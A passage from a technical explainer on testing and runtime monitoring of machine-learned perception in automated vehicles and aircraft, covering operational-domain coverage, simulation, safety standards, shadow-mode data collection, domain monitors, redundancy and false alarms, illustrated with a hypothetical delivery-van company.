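4. Repeat with another measure.

The suggestions from the first two steps need to be checked for plausibility. Sahu and Carlan mention that a coverage measure might recommend images with sunshine, snow and a rainbow.

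Sahu and Carlan tried the process on a network that recognises stop signs and another that marks the pixels belonging to railway track. For stop signs, the coverage measure showed that the test set had no snow. The network missed 3.33% of signs in the original images and 32.6% after they added artificial snow.

The railway test set already covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels (99.7%), but its only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the overlap between the predicted and true pixels fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. The coverage figure did not reflect this weakness because fog was not one of the labels.

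Other measures produced larger drops that are harder to interpret. Sahu and Carlan generated images to trigger combinations of neuron activity absent from the stop-sign test set. The network missed 98.33% of the signs in these images, but the images may not resemble anything on a road.

These results are good evidence that the networks are sensitive to artificial snow and fog. They are weaker evidence about real weather, because Sahu and Carlan lacked the resources to collect new images. Sahu and Carlan also did not compare their process with a simpler one, such as asking a railway engineer which weather was missing.

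A lower score on the extended test set is not an estimate of performance in operation. The network misses 18% of signs when half the stop-sign images have snow, but the weighted miss rate is 3.9% if snow makes up 2% of encounters with stop signs. Sahu and Carlan also suggest using the third step as a filter to control the size of the test set, but discarding new scenes that the network handles well would remove the evidence that a coverage claim needs.

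*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through a similar case for a detector of British traffic signs. PD ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. The example starts with about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, all from German roads. The data must cover every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. An analysis then finds too few images with heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones and check a random sample for realism.

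The six features have 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, that makes 74,304 combinations, more than the number of images. Even if many are impossible, most of the others would have very few real examples. Synthetic images can supply more examples of these, but the developers then need evidence that a network responds to synthetic rain as it does to real rain.

### Tests on both sides of the boundary

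To find false inclusions, the company can test the van just inside and just outside the ODD, with the outside tests on a closed track. Suppose the van copes with 2 mm of rain per hour but not with 10 mm. Testing at 6 mm, then halving the remaining range twice more, locates the limit to within 1 mm. If each of these three steps needs 29 scenes, the total is 87. This method works only if the van performs steadily worse as the rain gets heavier.

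A failure outside the boundary confirms that the exclusion was right and provides a labelled outside scene that the kernel method can use to trim the region. A success suggests a false exclusion. The company could then extend the domain, but only after testing the new part as thoroughly as the rest.

Hawkins describes such a search for fog, in which the selected model met its required precision up to a haze level of 0.5. That level is a setting in the image software, so the company would have to convert it into something a van can measure, such as visibility in metres, before writing such a limit into an ODD.

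The limit for one parameter can also depend on the others. Testing just inside and just outside both ends of ten ranges takes 40 conditions if the other parameters are held at typical values, but testing every combination of range ends takes 1,024. Tests near the boundary will miss unsafe conditions in the middle of a range, such as a narrow band of temperatures at which wet roads freeze.

Random tests throughout the derived ODD can find larger unsafe pockets. If the company picks 59 conditions at random from the region and the van handles all of them, the company can be 95% confident that less than 5% of the region is unsafe. At 29 scenes per condition, this requires 1,711 scenes. The 5% is a share of the region, though, and much of the driving can take place in a small part of the region.

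### What simulation can add

The company cannot reasonably wait for a child to run out between parked cars on a wet night, or stage it with a real child. It can simulate thousands of variations, but the van may behave differently in the simulator. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real data sim-to-real shift. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists it as one cause of mismatch between training data and operation.

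The company can measure part of this difference by recreating real tests in the simulator and applying prediction-powered inference, with simulated results in place of machine tags. Suppose the van fails in 5 of 200 real tests. These tests alone give a failure rate of 2.5%, with a standard error of 1.1 points. The company then recreates all 200 in the simulator and adds 10,000 purely simulated scenes, in which the van fails 2% of the time.

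If the simulator reproduces four of the five real failures and adds none, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If it reproduces only one and adds two false ones, the standard error is about 1.2 points, slightly larger than without the simulator. The simulator's failure rate would be similar in both cases, so matching the real van's average failure rate is poor evidence that a simulator is realistic; it has to fail in the same scenes as the van.

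The company has no real tests to recreate for the most dangerous combinations, so it has to assume that a correction measured with dummies on a dry track also holds for children on a wet road. EASA prefers test sets collected from real data, with synthetic data where appropriate, such as at or beyond the limits of an aircraft's flight envelope.

### What the standards require

The current edition of ISO 21448 dates from 2022, and ISO began work on a draft revision in July 2026. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, reached its third edition in 2023. EASA's published guidance is Issue 02 of its AI concept paper, from March 2024, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. Proposed Issue 03 adds advanced automation, in which a person may be remote or absent, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. In September, EASA still described both Issue 03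 and a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness from November 2025 as proposals.

On data completeness, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to analyse their datasets for shortcomings that could affect safety, specify countermeasures and trace the data requirements to the safety requirements. EASA describes more specific methods, such as dividing the domain into boxes and counting the data points in each. It also expects the test data to cover the whole ODD and the performance evaluation to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. As in the earlier example with six tests, covering all pairs can still leave most full combinations untested.

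ISO 21448 covers field monitoring in a clause on the operation phase, which gives topics to observe and a process for resolving problems. ISO/PAS 8800 requires dataset management to account for shortcomings that appear after deployment. EASA wants applicants to record data that show whether their assumptions about the ODD still hold. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test the claims in a safety case against experience.

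None of these documents sets a minimum number of scenes or minimum coverage. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, ISO 21448 requires the likelihood of meeting further unknown, unsafe scenarios to be "sufficiently low". EASA leaves the target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for monitoring to the applicant, and expects completeness to depend heavily on expert judgement. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. The precision of 0.90 that Hawkins uses comes from the worked example, not from ISO/PAS 8800.

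Leaving the threshold open makes sense, because a threshold that suits a slow delivery van would be far too lax for an airliner. But it also allows a company to choose its threshold after seeing its results. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, considers ISO 21448 and UL 4600 insufficient for data-driven AI, though it says so in a flyer for its own work on testing.

### When to stop

Once the company deliberately fills known gaps, its estimate of the unseen share is no longer a reliable guide to when it can stop. If it records one more scene for each of the 45 combinations it has seen only once, no combination will occur exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate will fall from 1.5% to zero, although the company has found no new combinations. If it instead finds the nine missing combinations and records each once, the estimate will rise from 1.5% to 1.8%, although the list is now more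 complete.

The company should therefore keep its targeted scenes separate from its random ones. Both can extend the list of known combinations, but only a fresh random sample can measure what is still missing from it. EASA similarly warns that if poor test results lead developers to change the data or the learning process, the old test set may no longer be valid and they may need a new, independent one.

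Repeated checking also raises the chance of a false claim. Suppose the true unseen share is just above 1%, and the company draws a fresh sample up to five times, stopping as soon as the 95% upper limit falls below 1%. The chance of a false claim could then be 23%. Using 99% confidence for each check keeps that chance below 5%, but it increases the smallest sample that can pass, one with no unfamiliar scenes, from 299 scenes to 459. The company should fix the number of checks in advance, along with the threshold and the end-of-test criteria for failures.

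Some failures should restart the safety process even when the overall statistics are good. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) examine a system that keeps a car in its lane. They argue that a gap in the data can make the system fail every time a certain input occurs, and that a low average failure rate does not resolve this problem. In their view, any reproducible failure during validation invalidates the earlier assumptions, so the safety process must be repeated. This rule is demanding because each repair may require thousands of new tests. A company could reasonably reuse results for parts of the system that it can show the repair did not affect.

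### Silent running and collection after release

In silent running, also called shadow mode, a person drives while the automated system receives sensor data and computes what it would do, but does not control the vehicle.

Installing the system in ordinary vans produces far more data than one prototype can. If the company equips 50 vans that each make four delivery runs a day, 250 days a year, it gets 50,000 drives a year. A condition that occurs on one drive in 10,000 would appear about five times. The prototype, at 60 drives a year, would have a 0.6% chance of meeting it in that time. Data from the 50 vans would also show how much individual units differ, and would include wet evenings when a safety driver might choose not to drive. However, the vans all share the town's weather, so for a storm or a cold spell the company has at most 250 independent days of data a year.

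The company probably can't store every scene, so the vans might upload only those in which the system was unsure or disagreed with the driver. Those scenes are useful for finding weaknesses, but they are another targeted sample. To estimate the unseen share, the company also needs the vans to upload scenes chosen at random. Otherwise it would never see scenes in which the system was confidently wrong but the driver happened to act the same way.

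Silent running tests perception better than driving decisions because, as in a replay, other road users cannot react to what the system would have done. It also cannot show the effects of having many automated vans on the road at once, like the backlog of requests that Waymo's vehicles created during the San Francisco power cut. To test driving decisions and the effects of many vans, the company needs data from vans that drive themselves.

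Collecting the same data after release puts other people at risk. With an unseen share of 1.5%, a fleet that meets 5,000 situations a day would meet 75 unfamiliar ones, and if it failed in a tenth of them, it would fail seven or eight times a day. In silent running, a person is driving in those situations. It therefore makes sense to measure the unseen share and the condition weights in silent running first, and then to study the van's effect on traffic with a small release.

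Collection has to continue after that, because new vehicles and road layouts will keep appearing. According to the National Academies, systems in open environments must be continually retrained and adapted using data collected on novelties. But released vans gather little data outside their ODD, since they are supposed to stop or hand over control there. If the company keeps the silent system in its human-driven vans, it can keep learning about the snow and fog that its automated vans avoid.

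## Fault tolerance for conditions outside the specification

Testing alone leaves the delivery company with an unseen share of up to 2.5%, and new conditions will keep appearing in the town. Fault tolerance deals with these conditions while the van is driving. When a domain monitor detects that conditions have left the ODD, the system limits what the van may do, for example by capping its speed, and brings it to a safe state if conditions don't improve. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), who surveyed safety monitors for machine-learned perception, consider such mechanisms essential in safety-critical applications.

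### From detection to a stop

Suppose the van enters a fog bank at 50 km/h. Its ODD requires at least 60 m of visibility. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) divides fog into five categories, the densest of which has visibility below 60 m.

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two lidar scans show visibility below the limit | 0.2 s | 3 m |
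| The monitor waits, in case the cause is spray from a lorry | 1.0 s | 14 m |
| The van slows gently to 20 km/h | 4.2 s | 41 m |
| The van continues at 20 km/h to a lay-by | 18.0 s | 100 m |
| The van brakes to a stop | 2.8 s | 8 m |

The rate of ten scans per second comes from a simulation in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022). The other figures assume gentle braking at 2 m/s² and a lay-by 100 m ahead.

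The van therefore drives for about 26 seconds in conditions that its ODD excludes, so the fallback has to work in fog. The van must also be able to stop for an obstacle during that time. From 50 km/h, two scans and emergency braking at 8 m/s² take about 2 seconds and 15 m. Terrosi and colleagues also allowed two seconds in their simulation.

Some monitors can detect a slow change, such as a change of season, but respond too slowly for a fog bank. SafeML, for example, has to collect a batch of recent inputs before it can compare their distribution with that of the training data. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) reports that SafeML needs 120 to 140 samples in a driving example with synthetic data. At ten samples per second, the van would travel 167 to 194 m before the monitor could respond.

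### Three kinds of domain monitor

Monitors differ in what they check, and each kind has typical gaps.

| Monitor | What it checks | A case it catches | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated conditions | Measurements against the written ODD, using a rain sensor or map | Rain above the permitted limit | Low sun, if nobody listed it |
| Unusual inputs (out-of-distribution detection) | Images or scans against the training data | A badly smeared lens | A new object with familiar colours and shapes |
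| The model's own uncertainty | The model's confidence or internal values | A half-hidden pedestrian with a low detection score | A confident mistake, such as classifying a scooter rider as a pedestrian |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), uses traffic signs to show why a vehicle might need three kinds of check. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD of a car developed for Europe, and a map could reveal that the car is in the wrong country. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD but has few training images, so a monitor of unusual inputs might flag it. The detector may also have failed to learn a sign that has plenty of training images. Because that sign resembles the training data, only a monitor of the model itself has much chance of catching the error.

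The review also divides detectors by design. A "filter" uses the model's own features, which saves computation but makes the detector's performance depend on the model's. A "wrapper" is a second algorithm around the model, which gives more independent predictions but requires more computation.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tests one monitor of each kind on a network that finds runways in images from landing aircraft. The monitor of stated conditions checks the aircraft's position and attitude against six permitted ranges. The monitor of unusual inputs measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any is extreme compared with the training images. The third monitor draws boxes around the internal values that the network produced for correct detections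 in training, and rejects detections whose values fall outside the boxes.

The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all test images.

| Monitor | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Share of rejected images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Stated conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
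| Unusual inputs | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Model's internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images to do so. Rejecting the same share at random would have reduced the accepted errors to 12.0%, so the monitors were only 1.5 points better than chance. Most of that advantage came from the monitor of the model's internal values.

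A monitor that checks the stated conditions can still be useful, because it keeps the aircraft within the conditions its safety case covers. But the network was wrong almost as often inside the permitted ranges as outside them. This is consistent with Ryan and McDermid's warning that the conditions that are difficult for people, such as fog, are not necessarily the ones that are difficult for a network. The landing study concludes that its monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

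The researchers also corrupted the images with noise, blur, fog and excess brightness but left the flight data unchanged, so the monitor of stated conditions could not detect the corruption. Under the strongest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images, and the monitor of its internal values detected only 6% of those errors. The monitor of unusual inputs detected all of them, but only because it rejected every image. With a medium "frosted" blur, it detected about 16% of the errors.

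### Other sensors, checkers and fallback controllers

A second system helps only in conditions where it still works and the main one fails. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of direct sunlight, which can blind a camera while a radar still measures distance. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that radar and lidar may miss the same stationary object, because the algorithms for both can have difficulty separating it from the background. A frozen or delayed data stream can also corrupt the measurements before the system combines them. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors.

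A simple, independent checker can catch some of a complex model's mistakes. *Perception Simplex* (2022) pairs neural-network perception with a lidar obstacle detector whose behaviour engineers can verify. A second copy of the network would help if a computer failed, but it would repeat the network's errors. The lidar detector can catch an obstacle the network misses if the obstacle reflects enough light, but it wouldn't help with a film of diesel on the road.

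A conservative fallback controller needs to remain safe in the conditions that made the main controller fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the simplest fallback as an "eyes closed" strategy of slowing down and stopping if all sensors fail. This works if the road ahead was clear and the vehicle can still brake, but ice could make both controllers fail. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) describes a system that can later return control to the neural network. The checker can also fail, so *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) requires a contingency plan for that case in an aircraft.

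Failures do not have to coincide every time to remove most of the benefit. If two systems each fail with a small probability *p*, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

If two systems each fail in 1% of scenes and their failures are independent, they fail together in 0.01% of scenes. If their failures have a correlation of 0.25, they fail together in 0.26% of scenes, and with a correlation of 0.6, in 0.60%.

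*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports such correlations for networks that classify handwritten letters and small photographs. Even with separate training data, different architectures and different methods of initialisation, the correlations were about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Networks that saw three-dimensional digits from different angles had a correlation of about 0.25. These are simple tasks, and real cameras and radars may differ more from each other. But proving that a correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly.

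### How much a monitor lowers the limit

The monitor enters the company's earlier inequality through the unseen share *u*. If it catches a share *c* of unseen conditions, and the fallback fails in a share *f* of the cases it catches, then

P(failure) ≤ P(failure in a seen combination) + (1 − c)u + cuf

With *c* = 90%, the undetected part of a 2.5% unseen share is 0.25%. If the fallback fails one time in 20, it adds 0.11%. Adding the 0.12% for seen combinations brings the total to about 0.5%, compared with 2.6% without a monitor. The company has to measure the 0.12% with the monitor switched on, because false alarms can cause failures in familiar conditions.

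The monitor's 90% detection rate has its own specification uncertainty. The company would probably measure it on examples people had already thought of, such as snow, smoke and tunnels. Even if those examples were representative, catching 90 of 100 independent ones would leave a 95% upper confidence limit of 16% on the miss rate. If they represent only 60% of the unseen conditions, and the monitor catches 90% of those but 30% of the rest, it catches 66% overall. The undetected share is then 0.85%, more than three times the original figure.

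Hodge and colleagues report that results depend heavily on the choice of outside samples, and that detectors can do well on known kinds of sample but poorly on new ones. In one experiment they review, a vision-language model detected outside images that resembled the training data with over 90% accuracy, but the researchers had given it the names of the outside classes, which the company cannot do for conditions that nobody has thought of.

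A better test is to run the monitor on the 1,000 fresh random scenes and count those that are unfamiliar but raise no alarm. If it catches all 15 unfamiliar scenes, the 97.5% upper limit on the undetected share is 0.37%. If it misses two, the limit is 0.72%. Both limits are above 0.25%, but they don't depend on examples the company chose. The company must not have used these scenes to design or tune the monitor.

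### False alarms and dangerous stops

Some unfamiliar conditions are harmless. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. The robot should also work under black ceilings, but a monitor may raise an alarm because the images look different. Frequent false alarms slow a system down and make its operators distrust it.

They can also make it less safe. The earlier fleet meets 5,000 situations a day, of which 75 are unfamiliar, and it would fail in a tenth of those 75. A monitor that catches 90% of the unfamiliar situations raises about 68 correct alarms a day and prevents about seven failures, if the fallback works. Suppose that one stop in 100 causes an accident as serious as the failures the monitor prevents.

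| False-alarm rate in familiar situations | Alarms per day | Failures prevented | Accidents caused by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 117 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 560 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| 20% | 1,053 | 6.8 | 10.5 |

Above a false-alarm rate of about 12%, the monitor does more harm than good.

Hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, which Terrosi and colleagues note is common in road tests of some automated vehicles. A van that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that crawls off it, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. The company therefore has to define the safe state separately for each place. It also has to plan for fog that stops every van at once, which could block roads much as Waymo's vehicles did during the San Francisco power cut.

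### Monitors that share the ODD's blind spots

A monitor built from the same labelled data as the ODD may have the same gaps. It will certainly have exactly the same gaps if the company uses the kernel affinity from its derived ODD as the monitor, because any dangerous condition that the ODD wrongly includes will also pass the monitor.

The objection is weaker for a monitor that flags unusual inputs. If the summer recordings contain no snow, the first snowy image should look unusual, because the monitor detects what the data lacks. But if annotators mislabel a few foggy scenes as clear and these enter the reference data, the monitor may fail to flag fog. Hodge and colleagues describe a comparison of 20 detection algorithms in which unreliable labels clearly reduced performance, in ways that were hard to predict.

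*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a monitor that receives the same inputs as the model. If diesel leaves no trace in those inputs, neither the monitor nor the model can respond to it. A model's own confidence is no more independent. Farhad and colleagues point out that it comes from the same training data and is prone to the same noise and biases.

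Monitors based on physical limits don't require a list of every condition. For example, the van could always drive slowly enough to stop within the distance its lidar can see. If the lidar can see 15 m, and the van takes 0.2 seconds to react and can brake at 4 m/s² on a wet road, its maximum speed is 37 km/h. The same rule works for fog, smoke and heavy snow. However, it assumes a value for the grip of the tyres. On ice, where the van might brake at only 1 m/s², the safe speed is 19 km/h. The company would need to measure grip separately or choose a cautious value.

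Limits learned from data are less dependable. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use simulation runs to refine the boundaries of an ODD for automated parking. In one set of light and visibility conditions, their published rules exclude speeds above 44 km/h but allow speeds above 57 km/h in light rain. This looks like an artefact of the simulation runs, and a monitor that used the rules would reproduce it.

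Separate data and sensors make a monitor more likely to catch what the main system misses, but they do not guarantee it. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, separate training data reduced the correlation between failures more than a different architecture did, but only from about 0.7 to 0.6.

Terrosi and colleagues found that failures coincided even when the monitor used a separate sensor and no machine learning. They trained a neural network to drive in a simulator and added a lidar monitor that could apply the brakes. They then ran the same 2,400 scenarios with the network at several stages of training.

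| Traffic | Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Earlier | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Default | Later | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Earlier | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Later | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With more training, the network learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented. The remaining hazards were harder for the monitor to handle, so the better network made the whole vehicle less safe. Assuming that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes would have understated the later crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels. The simulated car was far less safe than a real product, so these figures show that the effect can happen, but not how common it is.

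The delivery company could see the same effect without changing its monitor. Each time it adds an easily recognised condition, such as snow, to its tests and training data, the remaining unseen conditions may be harder to detect on average. The 90% figure would then be too high for them. Retraining can also make a model worse in some situations. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), retraining an aircraft taxiing controller on its known failures reduced failures overall, but the original controller did better in some cases. The company should therefore test the van, monitor and fallback together after every significant change to the software or the list of conditions.
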